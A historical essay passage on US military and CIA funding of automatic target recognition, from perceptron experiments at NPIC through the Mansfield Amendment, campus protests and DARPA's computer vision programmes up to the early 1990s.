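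His staff thought learning machines were promising but all shared a weakness, because someone or something had to standardise the size and orientation of an image first, a step they called prenormalisation. A perceptron needs it because each of its association units takes input from fixed points on the retina. When a ship turns by 45 degrees, its image falls on different points and activates different units, whose weights may never have been trained on ships. In principle, the operator can train the machine on every version. But with 10 sizes, 36 angles and 100 positions, a single silhouette has 36,000 versions, and the machine has to distinguish all of them from everything else. Cain's programme ruled this out as too complex.

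The amount of film was also a problem. At 20 points per millimetre, well below what the film could record, the Mark I's 400-point retina would have covered one square millimetre. A U-2 carried two rolls of film, each 5,000 feet long. The Mark I would have needed about three million separate images to inspect a strip one millimetre wide along the length of both rolls.

NPIC paid the Falls Church company to solve the prenormalisation problem. The CIA's *Research and Development Project Approval Request for an Automatic Target Recognition Study* (1965) says there had been little hope of a successful device until someone solved it. The request classes the proposed next study as applied research and predicts an operational system within about two years if the study succeeds.

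The company's answer was a scanner that viewed the image through a long, narrow slit instead of point by point. As the slit swept across the picture, a detector measured the total light coming through it, producing a signal that rose and fell. If an aircraft was further to the right, the same rise and fall came later. To handle rotation, the scanner repeated the sweep with slits at many angles, because a rotated aircraft gave the same set of signals in a different order.

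The electronics then had to ignore when each signal arrived. One way is to split the signal into waves of different frequencies and keep only the strength of each. If *G*(*ω*) describes the wave of frequency *ω* in the original signal, a delay of *c* seconds turns it into *G*(*ω*)e^(−i*ωc*), and

|*G*(*ω*)e^(−i*ωc*)| = |*G*(*ω*)|,

so the strength stays the same. The company built one processor on this principle, which reduced each picture to 400 numbers. A second processor compared the signal with ten standard wave shapes and counted the matches. Either way, a learning program then adjusted its weights after mistakes until it made none on the training images.

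### What the machines scored

The company's final report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), shows that the slit scanner let the program recognise tanks in different orientations, as intended. In one test, after learning to pick out tanks in one orientation, the program recognised 178 of 206 tanks rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rate was between 83% and 90% at each angle, and chance could easily account for the differences.

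In tests on new images, the machine recognised 88.9% of the tanks but only 61.4% of the pictures without tanks, so it raised false alarms on the other 38.6%. The report gives an overall score of 84.3%, which implies that about five in six of the test pictures showed a tank. Tanks appear in a far smaller share of real reconnaissance pictures, so the overall score overstates how well the machine would have done on them.

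The company tested the frequency processor on a larger mixed set of 879 images, with man-made objects such as tanks, roads and buildings as the targets. It found 76.9% of the targets and raised false alarms on 36.8% of the other images. Even these figures overstate its performance, because most of the company's experiments tested the machine on shifted or rotated copies of its training images.

The last column below gives the result of the false-alarm formula for film on which one image in 100 contains a target. Someone choosing images at random would be right 1% of the time.

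| System | Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that would be right if 1 image in 100 held a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell program, 1962 | Artificial silhouettes | 98.7% | 3.0% | 25% |
| Slit scanner, wave-shape processor, 1966 | Tanks against background | 88.9% | 38.6% | 2.3% |
| Slit scanner, frequency processor, 1966 | Man-made objects against background | 76.9% | 36.8% | 2.1% |

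As a first filter, the tank detector would have let interpreters skip about three-fifths of the film, but it would have missed one tank in nine. Intelligence officers were unlikely to accept that miss rate. The company observed that a false alarm about missiles in Cuba would have been embarrassing, but missing them could have been disastrous.

Some of the trouble was bad luck. Conflex I's memory failed during the project, and the company had to simulate the machine on computers so small that most experiments could compare only two classes. NPIC also dropped the plan to design a prototype. The company suspected that it had over-trained the program by requiring it to classify every example correctly, including very poor ones. Above all, the company lacked photographs. It asked for several hundred examples of each of several hundred kinds of target, and complained that nobody could compare results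 because every firm in the field chose its own test photographs. Murray had warned in 1961 that the variety of non-targets would be the larger difficulty, and the false alarms five years later support his warning.

### The contract without the perceptron

In January 1966, before the company had delivered its report, NPIC awarded another contract for automatic target recognition. O'Connor identifies it as the first such NPIC effort without the perceptron. The contract's justification lists four promising systems, two for Army laboratories, one for the Army's mapping agency and one for the Air Force, and cites "serious deficiencies" in all of them. Work under the contract continued into 1967.

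In 1967 the Mark I went from Cornell to the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, which still owns it. O'Connor attributes this to NPIC's decision. That may be right, but the Navy had paid for the machine and the Office of Naval Research arranged the transfer, so the Navy's loss of interest in 1963 would explain it just as well. The perceptron's learning method remained in use at NPIC after the name was dropped, since the program in the Falls Church tests corrected its weights in essentially the same way.

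O'Connor attributes the failure to the lack of fast enough computers, enough training images and enough storage, none of which existed until decades later. All three mattered, but the engineers of the time saw preparing the image as the main problem. Even with more computing power, they would still have needed a method for separating an object from its background.

### The Army's own machines

The Army had the same problem closer to the battlefield, where an interpreter's report is useful only if it arrives before the enemy moves. By 1965 its mapping agency wanted automatic classification for combat maps, and its electronics command was funding a screening system for interpreters in the field. The Navy was developing a similar system for hunting submarines.

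Much of the Army's work came from its signal laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. In the early 1960s the laboratory hired the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, which later did computer vision research for DARPA. The SRI report *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, by Brain, Childress and colleagues, includes plans for a small machine that would process all parts of a pattern in parallel. The project produced the MINOS machines, which learned by adjusting weights, as the perceptron did.

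SRI began, as the Cornell group had, by trying to simplify the photograph. The project summary that SRI lists under Duda and Munson (1967) describes a photographic method that removes the greys and fine detail and leaves a solid outline around the main features of a landscape. Printers already used a similar technique. They made a positive copy of a negative, with exactly matching contrast, and laid one on top of the other. Where the negative was dark, the positive was light by the same amount, so the picture cancelled out to an even grey. If the two layers were slightly out of line, or one was slightly blurred, the cancellation failed along the edges and only outlines remained. SRI thought this method, which required no computer, might help prepare aerial photographs for a recognition machine.

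MINOS II was one of the four systems that NPIC found seriously deficient in 1966. The SRI group's best-known results came from hand-printed characters, which are much easier to separate from their background than a truck in the woods.

In 1962 and 1963 Philco, an electronics company, studied for the Army what Thomas Harley and colleagues called semi-automatic imagery screening, which would now be called aided recognition. Two members of the group, Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, published a paper in 1964 on designing recognition systems by statistical analysis. Their method calculates the weight given to each measurement from a sample of images instead of reaching it through repeated corrections. In the simplest version, the weight is the difference between the measurement's average for targets and its average for non-targets, divided by its variance. A measurement therefore counts for a lot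 if it differs sharply between the two classes and varies little within them. The method doesn't need a learning machine, but it depends just as heavily on the sample.

Little of this was secret, and a civilian engineer could read about the Army's approach in any good library. Harley, Kanal and Randall published an article on the design of automatic screening systems in 1968, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted it in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, a collection of important papers in the field.

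### The network that learned the weather

A well-known story in AI appears to be about this work. The Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it performs perfectly until someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the network has only learned to tell the weather apart. Teachers use the story to warn that a system may exploit an accidental difference between two sets of pictures. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about the story's origins, quotes a version printed in 1992, which places the events "in the early days of the perceptron" and calls them a legend. The 1992 date rules out a later collection of military images as the original experiment.

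Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin, computer scientists who worked in the field at the time, both gave accounts of it. In Minsky's version, the difference came from how two rolls of film had been developed. Fredkin said that the story came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. By his account, the weather explanation began as his objection, and he did not claim that anyone had tested it.

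The CIA's documents confirm that in 1965 a learning machine descended from the perceptron trained on photographs with and without US Army tanks, under a government contract. They also show that some of the target images in the Falls Church tests included opaque edges and other markings unrelated to the target, which a program could have learned to look for. The company mentioned these markings in its list of materials but did not discuss whether they had affected the scores.

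The rest does not fit, because the tank detector never performed perfectly, and its makers blamed its failures on over-training and a shortage of images. Sunshine probably would not have caused it to make errors either, because its wave-shape processor used a form of statistical correlation, which normally gives the same result when a whole signal becomes stronger or weaker. The older Mark I would have been more susceptible, since a brighter picture switched on more of its light sensors.

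*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a survey of the story's many versions, concludes that the incident probably never happened. The documents support that conclusion, at least for NPIC's own contractor. The story most likely began with a real experiment on tanks and a sensible question from the audience that later retellings presented as a discovery.

### How the research reached the photo-interpreters

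NPIC could learn about the perceptron from open sources, without going to Rosenblatt. Murray had published his results in 1961 in *Photogrammetric Engineering*, a journal Lundahl had once edited. Both briefings in March 1963 were unclassified, and the work became secret only when NPIC wrote down what it wanted the machines to find. The papers in NPIC's files included reprints from ordinary engineering conferences. None was by Rosenblatt, who by then was working on other things.

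The Navy's withdrawal in 1963, for budgetary reasons, also shows how little the loss of one sponsor could change. Within weeks, another agency's staff were recommending that NPIC step in, and the Air Force was already paying for a machine based on the same idea. No one in these records refused to do the work or tried to stop it. Lundahl and Cain had money, a clear need and willing contractors, but in 1966 the best machine they had paid for still classified more than a third of the pictures without targets as having them.

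## The Mansfield Amendment and the campus protests, 1967–1973

The CIA's and the Army's contractors met no organised resistance until the Vietnam War. By the autumn of 1967 students were pressing their universities to give up laboratories that worked for the Pentagon, and in 1969 Congress restricted the research the Pentagon could fund. Together, the protests and the law were the first large attempt to separate American university science from the military.

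Universities first restricted secret research, which is hard to reconcile with teaching and open publication. In October 1967, The Wall Street Journal's *Scholars and Secrecy* reported that Stanford, New York University and the University of Minnesota were tightening their rules on classified contracts, and that some universities were cancelling such work. Such rules would not have affected the perceptron, because Frank Rosenblatt's theory and the results of the ship and aircraft tests had appeared in open journals.

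### Three universities give up their laboratories

Cornell owned the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (CAL) in Buffalo, where Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron. *Systems Research at CAL*, a 1966 magazine advertisement for the laboratory, describes its research on missile defence since the mid-1950s, including the problem of telling objects apart by radar. The laboratory also worked on chemical and biological warfare, and on counter-insurgency in Thailand.

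In October 1967 Cornell's faculty was due to vote on whether to keep the laboratory, which it had voted to keep the year before. The student newspaper presented the opposing views of two professors who had held administrative posts there. Franklin Moore, an engineer, wanted to keep it, and Rosenblatt wanted to let it go. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, Rosenblatt said that the people in Buffalo had long thought they "would be better off without Cornell". He also mentioned a proposal to open the laboratory's research to all the colleges in the area, which would have given more universities a connection with a military laboratory. None of the reasons they report him giving concerned weapons. The newspaper's editors also wanted a separation, but because they thought secret research for a few clients had no place in a university.

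Cornell agreed to sell the laboratory in 1968, but a legal challenge delayed the sale, and in 1972 the laboratory became an independent company, Calspan. Calspan's own history attributes the split to a "lack of significant interaction" between the university and the laboratory. This explanation is close to Rosenblatt's argument and very different from the students'.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), scientists and students called a one-day research stoppage on 4 March 1969 to discuss the misuse of science. The faculty organisers, who called themselves the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted to redirect research from military technology to environmental and social problems. Protests soon focused on MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and was working on guidance for Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile.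 MIT renamed the laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and made it an independent non-profit organisation in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which twenty years later proposed the classic design for recognising targets in radar images.

In April 1969, Stanford students occupied an electronics laboratory that did classified research. They also objected to military work at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which the university owned and which had built the MINOS learning machines for the Army. Many of the protesters wanted Stanford to control SRI more closely and stop it from doing certain kinds of research. Instead, the trustees separated SRI from the university, and it became independent in 1970.

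The defence work continued at all three laboratories. Draper went on to design the guidance for Trident, Poseidon's successor. SRI later did computer vision research for the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. Calspan continued to do flight research for the Air Force. After separation, the universities no longer had to answer for secret work done in their name. But Cornell, MIT and Stanford also gave up the power to forbid particular kinds of research at the laboratories, as the Stanford protesters who had asked for more control had foreseen.

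### What the law prohibited

In November 1969 Congress added a condition to the annual bill authorising military spending. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred spending the bill's funds on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Dobson and Mosteirin mistakenly give his state as Wisconsin.

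Mansfield objected that universities depended too heavily on the armed forces, but he was not trying to stop weapons research. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (*Physics Today*, February 1970) quotes his figures, which showed that the Defense Department planned to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, against $277 million from the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). Mansfield suggested reducing the military figure to a quarter of the NSF's by the middle of 1971, which on his numbers meant about $69 million, a cut of 78%. Congress could then decide whether to give the NSF more money or let the total fall, which in his view "would not be a national calamity". He argued that the military should obtain only the research that met its known requirements.

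The amendment therefore worked against most of what the protesters wanted. It would cut military funding for research with no evident military use and leave funding for weapons research in place.

The Pentagon at first replied that it had always funded only relevant research and would need no new review. Mansfield was furious, and David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, promised to comply. On 2 December 1969 Packard ordered project managers to write a plain statement connecting each project to a military function, and to end any project without such a connection. The National Academy of Sciences declined to help with the review because it wanted to judge science on merit, not military relevance.

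John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, disputed Mansfield's figures, saying they included applied and classified work. He also opposed handing the basic research over to the NSF. He argued that the military needed direct contact with scientists to notice useful results early and adjust its plans, and that the NSF, without constant exposure to military problems, would be an "unnecessary and ineffective middleman". If Foster was right, the Pentagon was paying for access to researchers as well as for their results, and a civilian sponsor could replace the funding but not the military's access.

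His deputy Donald MacArthur told the magazine that it was very hard to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". Section 203 did not define how many steps were too many, though the words "direct and apparent" suggest a single step. Most basic research takes several. The perceptron had taken at least two, from a theory of memory to a machine that learned letters, and then to silhouettes of ships.

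The strict wording lasted less than a year. Under *Public Law 91-441*, which replaced it in October 1970, the secretary of defense had only to judge that a project had a "potential relationship" to a military function. This test was far weaker because almost any research has a potential military use, and the official who wanted to fund a project now worked for the person who judged it.

### How many projects failed

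At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined how the Pentagon had applied the original wording. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, completed in June 1970, gives the results for basic research.

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
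| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| All | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% |

Only 220 of the rejected projects had money from the 1970 budget. Their funding totaled $8.8 million, about 2% of that year's funds for basic research. Most of it had already gone to the researchers or to the services' own laboratories, so the Pentagon cancelled $2.2 million of planned spending. These figures understate the loss somewhat, because most projects received money year by year and some had done so for more than a decade.

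The reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because any application was too remote. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics and a study of whistling swans that was meant to prevent collisions with aircraft. The Navy stopped paying for research on tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. It also ended a 14-year project on how animals learn skilled movements, because the subjects were rats and primates, not people.

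GAO found that the reviewers had no common standard. Five of 200 general physics projects failed the Navy's first two rounds of review, but 47 failed in the end. An Air Force committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a more senior official reinstated 73 of them because they might help communications and surveillance. Officials told GAO that the "proper phrases" could make nearly any research look relevant. The Navy had an official category for projects that failed as written but would pass with changes to the title or stated objectives.

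Research on recognition was in a strong position under such a test. When an Army research office had to decide what counted as a military function, its examples included surveillance, target acquisition and night vision. Unlike a mathematician working on curved spaces, a researcher studying how machines classify images could claim a direct connection to any of these. ARPA passed all its projects, including one called "Perception, Cognition and Information Processing" that had about $300,000 for 1970. GAO doubted whether several of ARPA's behavioural science projects were military at all.

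### Writing down a military purpose

The projects that survived now needed a written military justification, and researchers did not always recognise their own work in it. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) compared the professors' proposals for all 111 Pentagon contracts active at Stanford on 9 February 1971 with the descriptions that military officials had filed for the same projects.

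One professor was studying amorphous semiconductors, solids whose atoms do not form a regular crystal. The Army described the work as connected to the light-sensitive surfaces in night-viewing devices, but the professor protested that there was "absolutely no connection." The Navy supported a particle accelerator whose physics had no apparent military use. An assistant secretary of the Navy explained that it was interested in the accelerator's huge refrigerator because the same cooling technique could improve radar and electronic warfare.

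Noam Chomsky, who taught linguistics at MIT, has argued that the justifications meant little and that "the military didn't care what you were doing". He saw the Pentagon as a convenient way to fund the future high-tech economy with taxpayers' money. Glantz and Albers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. By their account, each proposal needed approval from outside referees, who judged its scientific merit, and from scientists in a military laboratory, who judged its usefulness. Since the Pentagon received four to ten times as many proposals as it could fund, it didn't need to tell anyone what to study. Professors could sincerely follow their curiosity even though the Pentagon chose whom to fund according to military plans.

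This explains the semiconductor dispute better than Chomsky's view does, but Glantz and Albers described the system as more orderly than it was. GAO found that the Army had supported a project in algebraic topology, a branch of pure mathematics, for ten years, although none of the Army laboratories consulted about renewals had found the work significant for the Army. Some officials evidently funded good science and left the question of its use for later. Mathematics was one of the fields that suffered in the review, which suggests that the amendment mostly removed such exceptions.

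Glantz and Albers concluded that the amendment had not significantly changed the nature of Stanford's defence work, because most of the contracts were older than the law and already met its requirements. The Pentagon, commenting on their study, admitted "some truth" in the claim that the amendment had caused the differences between the two sets of descriptions. Officials had begun to spell out military relevance more carefully, but the universities' proposals still did not have to mention it. A professor could therefore still think of a project as pure science while its contract described it as work on night vision.

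### Rosenblatt's last years

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid 30% of Rosenblatt's salary until at least 1969, but his contract ended in 1971. Colleagues recalled that he had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that the money "melted like summer snow". They called him a victim of the new priorities.

They were probably right in part. By then Rosenblatt was studying whether extracts from the brains of trained rats could transfer what the rats had learned, and was looking for planets around other stars. The Navy was cutting both fields. It had judged research on animal learning too remote from naval needs and had rejected 13 of the 31 astronomy projects that GAO examined. But the rat experiments produced no reliable results, so Rosenblatt might have lost his funding under any rules. The Pentagon was also cutting its total budget for basic and applied research by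 13 to 15% in 1970, more than MacArthur expected section 203 to remove.

His politics had changed too. In 1961 he gave a CIA officer a report on Soviet research into neural networks, based on conversations with a Soviet scientist at a conference in Germany. His contacts with the CIA appear to have ended by the mid-1960s. In December 1967 he wrote a statement supporting Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running for president as an opponent of the war, and asked other professors to sign it. In 1968 he put aside his research and teaching for about three months to campaign in New Hampshire and California, and he lent the campaign $1,000 to print a booklet.

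It is much less certain whether Rosenblatt came to regret the perceptron. Dobson and Mosteirin write that his opposition to the war "appeared to be connected" to a sense that the products of his research were now weapons in it. In the Dartmouth interview *Probing the Origins of Computer Vision*, Dobson said "I think" Rosenblatt wanted to distance himself from his earlier work. Both statements are inferences, though reasonable ones. In 1967, two months before he began to organise for McCarthy, Rosenblatt had the chance to attack the Buffalo laboratory's military work in the student newspaper but talked about administration instead.

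Dobson and Mosteirin also state that Rosenblatt knew the Navy and the CIA were using the Mark I to locate military targets. But the known Navy experiments used slides of silhouettes, and the CIA's papers do not show that its staff ever used the machine in an operation. Rosenblatt may well have known about the tests. He drowned in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his forty-third birthday. His withdrawal from military research, whether or not he chose it, came a decade after others had taken up his idea.

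### How much the universities lost

The size of the amendment's effect depends on whether one counts only the cuts made in the review or also the later decline in Pentagon funding. The review removed about 2% of one year's basic research money. *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants*, published in Harvard's student newspaper in 1969, reported that the bill could end most of the university's defence grants "but probably won't". *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that the Pentagon's funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

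Both findings can be true. Gross and colleagues measured the whole withdrawal, which they attribute to political pressures, and section 203 was only one of those pressures. Officials may also have become more cautious than the law required. GAO reported that although Packard had said the amendment did not change policy, the Air Force's Office of Scientific Research lost 115 projects, a tenth of its total.

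The NSF made up part of the loss. Its budget request for 1971 included extra money for good projects that the Pentagon had dropped, and in 1972 it took over a group of university materials science laboratories from ARPA. Congress declared in the 1970 law that the NSF should provide a larger share of support for basic research. But Gross and colleagues found fewer university scientists, fewer new PhDs and less published research after the cuts, which suggests that civilian money did not fully replace the military's.

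They also found that the cuts harmed the military in the long run. Fewer PhDs went to work for defence companies, and in the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined. This is the best evidence from the period that taking military money out of universities can slow military technology. The effect took time to appear, however, and the cuts also did unintended damage to civilian science.

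Artificial intelligence seems to have suffered less than its reputation suggests. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership reflects interest in a field, not its funding, and Haigh accepts that ARPA's stricter demands hurt a few famous laboratories, such as those at MIT and Stanford. He dates the restriction on ARPA to a 1973 law, but the Mansfield Amendment had already applied to the agency in 1970.

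ARPA had begun to change even before that. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned the agency towards work of real military importance. From January 1970, anyone requesting a new or extended project had to explain its relevance to a specific military function. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, by Science for the People, a group of scientists formed during the protests, describes how the Pentagon renewed its ties with universities after the mid-1970s. By then ARPA was starting a new programme on computer vision, and its managers knew from the outset that they would have to explain how the armed forces would benefit.

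## ARPA's computer vision programmes, 1975–1993

ARPA, which had become DARPA in 1972, called the new programme Image Understanding and opened it with a workshop in March 1975. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the agency's computing office, explained the programme's purpose to the 31 people there. *Image Understanding Workshop* (Baumann, 1978), the proceedings of a later meeting, reports that he wanted the agency to get general methods by "driving the research in particular directions", rather than pay for engineering solutions to individual military problems. After five years, though, the armed forces were to have methods they could use without much further research, and a demonstration that "an important DOD problem has been solved".

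An image understanding program had to describe the scene in a picture, including which objects were there and how they were arranged, whereas the perceptron had sorted pictures into classes. Describing a scene required some knowledge of the world. David Carlstrom, the lieutenant colonel who managed the programme, suggested uses in photo-interpretation, mapping, weather forecasting, surveillance and the guidance of remotely piloted vehicles.

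According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, Licklider's superior George Heilmeier demanded a practical application from every project. Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, thought AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". The strict wording of the Mansfield Amendment had lapsed in 1970, but he applied a similar test from inside the agency. Basic research fell from all of the computing office's funding in the 1960s to 42% by 1980.

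### Universities, companies and an Army laboratory

By 1978 seven universities had contracts: Carnegie Mellon, Maryland, MIT, Purdue, Rochester, Southern California and Stanford. So did the research institute SRI and five companies, Control Data, Honeywell, Hughes, Lockheed and Westinghouse. Roland and Shiman put DARPA's spending on the programme at over $4 million by 1984. Over nine years and 13 contractors, that would be about $34,000 a year each, which seems far too little, so the figure probably omits much of the money.

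Carlstrom paired some of the universities with companies that could build hardware. In 1976 he assembled a team to develop automatic target cueing, a form of aided recognition. Azriel Rosenfeld and David Milgram at the University of Maryland devised the recognition methods, and Westinghouse worked out how to put them on chips. The Army's night-vision laboratory, where John Johnson had measured how well people recognise vehicles, supervised the work.

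The team first worked out how many false alarms an operator could tolerate. With 20 seconds to look and a machine processing 3 to 10 images a second, the operator could cope with 0.5 to 1.8 false alarms per image. Processing speed also mattered because the mark on the screen lagged behind the target. If the mark is a box twice as long as a 20-foot vehicle, the vehicle can move 10 feet before it starts to leave the box. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the system can therefore keep up with vehicles crossing the view at about 30 feet per second, or 33 kilometres an hour.

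Westinghouse built and demonstrated one chip, which sorted electrical pulses by size, a step that several of Maryland's methods needed. It estimated that the whole system would take up 11¼ by 7½ inches of silicon, nearly the size of a sheet of paper. Its engineers expected better recognition to eventually make the human observer unnecessary in some uses, such as a missile that finds its own target. This work came three years into a programme that Licklider had set up to develop general methods.

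DARPA charged some of its vision research to budget code 6.1, the line for basic research. *Automatic Knowledge Acquisition For Aerial Image Interpretation* (McKeown and Harvey, 1987) describes one such project, which aimed to give a program the knowledge it needs to interpret aerial photographs of airports, suburbs and cities.

### ACRONYM: recognising an aircraft from its geometry

ACRONYM was probably the most elegant system to come out of the programme. Rodney Brooks developed it as a doctoral student at Stanford with his supervisor, Thomas Binford, and Russell Greiner. Unlike a perceptron, it needed no training examples. It started from a three-dimensional model of the object and predicted how the object would look from the camera's position.

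A user first described the object as a set of simple solids, each the shape a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along a line. A circle moving along a straight line gives an aircraft's fuselage, and a flat, shrinking cross-section gives a wing. The user could enter a range for each measurement, so one model could cover all wide-bodied airliners, and narrower ranges could pick out a Boeing 747 or a Lockheed L-1011.

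*The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks, Greiner and Binford, 1979) summarises the next steps. Rules predicted how the object would appear from the given viewpoint. From above, for example, a fuselage looks like a long strip with parallel edges, and the wings look like two tapering strips that join it at known angles. A separate program found edges in the photograph and linked them into strips. A matching program then searched for strips with the predicted shapes and connections.

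Each match also told the program something about the camera. If an aircraft of length *L* lies flat on the ground and a camera with focal length *f* photographs it from directly above at height *h*, its image has length

*p* = *fL* / *h*.

Suppose the camera's focal length *f* is 15 centimetres and an aircraft's fuselage measures 3 millimetres on the film. If the aircraft is a 747, which is about 70 metres long, the camera was at 3,500 metres. If it is an L-1011, which is about 54 metres long, the camera was at 2,700 metres. The two types have similar proportions, so the image of one aircraft is not enough to identify it unless the height is known. But if a second aircraft in the same photograph measures 3.9 millimetres, the height is about 2,690 metres if it is a 747 and 2,080 if it is an L-1011. Both aircraft must give the same height, so the first is an L-1011 and the second is a 747.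 ACRONYM reasoned this way with ranges of values and rejected inconsistent interpretations.

Brooks tested ACRONYM on aerial photographs of airliners at San Francisco airport. It recognised aircraft as wide-bodied jets and could sometimes narrow down the type, but he tried too few pictures to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The system also depended entirely on the strips it extracted from the image. If a shadow or a fuel truck broke up the outline of a wing, the matching program had nothing to match. The Cornell group had run into the same difficulty with its silhouettes in 1962. Somebody also had to write a model of every object by hand.

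All of this was public. VisionBib's bibliography *ACRONYM and SUCCESSOR Papers* shows that Brooks presented the work at DARPA's 1981 workshop and at an international AI conference that year, then published it in ordinary journals.

### SCORPIUS and RADIUS

DARPA also had more direct ways of getting the methods to military users. SRI's scientific goal was to find out how a program could combine different kinds of knowledge to interpret an image, but its researchers pursued this using aerial photographs for mapping or intelligence. With money from DARPA and the Defense Mapping Agency, SRI then built a shared computer system for testing the programme's results. According to Hanson (1983), in *Overview of the Image Understanding Testbed*, the system's main purpose was to transfer technology to the mapping agency and other defence organisations.

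In the mid-1980s DARPA and the CIA started SCORPIUS, a project to search reconnaissance images automatically with the new parallel computers. Its successor in the early 1990s, RADIUS, had a more modest aim. An analyst first built a three-dimensional model of a site, such as an airfield. The software lined up each new image with the model and could then check places the analyst had chosen, such as a parking area, for changes.

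RADIUS used geometric models, as ACRONYM had, but its software started with the buildings' locations, so there were far fewer things it could mistake for a target. This approach also suited the routine checking that had taken up so much of the CIA interpreters' time during the Cuban missile crisis. The agencies had moved from automatic recognition back towards aided recognition because general recognition remained too hard.

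### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983 DARPA announced a much larger programme. It estimated the cost at about $600 million over five years in its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), and the total over the decade came to roughly a billion dollars. DARPA promised three military applications: a vehicle that drives itself, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help admirals manage battles. It gave detailed figures for the first three years, in millions of dollars.

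| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Underlying technology, such as computers, chips, vision and speech | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Shared facilities | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

Only 16% of this money was for the applications. The Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, attributes the applications' prominence to Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop the technology and let uses for it emerge. Cooper thought Congress would not pay for that, so he built the proposal around weapons and other military systems, and Kahn eventually gave way.

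The vision researchers were to develop the programs that would let the self-driving vehicle see. These programs were to recognise simple terrain by 1986, recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain by 1990, and carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene by 1992. DARPA expected the same technology to help cruise missiles navigate and home in on targets. It estimated that the vehicle would need between 10 and 100 billion instructions a second, though elsewhere in the plan it put the figure at a trillion. The most powerful conventional computers ran at 30 to 40 million.

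### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and he compromised on a schedule they still thought was too hard.

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box about the size of a small truck, with its sensors in a single large eye at the front. One program, adapted from the University of Maryland's work, took images from a colour video camera, found the edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program compared this line with earlier ones, rejected it if it looked wrong and planned a path, which a third program used to steer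 the vehicle.

At the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace. It used computer vision for 870 metres (86%) and estimated its position for the rest. By November it could take a sharp bend and turn around at a junction, and it had a laser scanner to measure distances.

These were real achievements, but they depended on the road. DARPA had scheduled its work so that the new research came too late for the early demonstrations. MIT, for example, didn't get its vision contract until three months after the first demonstration, so Martin Marietta had to use parts that were already on sale. Carnegie Mellon tested its own methods on a smaller vehicle in a Pittsburgh park. Its vision system sometimes misidentified tree trunks as roads, because trunks have sharper edges than grey asphalt, and the researchers marked the path with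 masking tape.

DARPA dropped the goal of reconnaissance in a changing scene when it revised its plans in 1987, and stopped funding the vehicle by the end of the decade. Speech recognition beat its targets, but Roland and Shiman conclude that vision fell farthest short of its goals of all the AI research in the initiative. Computers had become fast enough to take in the images, but nobody had a method for interpreting them as quickly and accurately as a person does.

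### The Pilot's Associate and the return of neural networks

The Pilot's Associate used five linked expert systems, programs that apply rules based on specialists' knowledge, to plan missions, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. It did not process images. DARPA paid Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft a total of $22 million from 1986, and the companies paid half the costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter. In a simulation in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evading an attack, but it took three hours to work through half an hour of flight. The project ended around 1991 without the system entering service.

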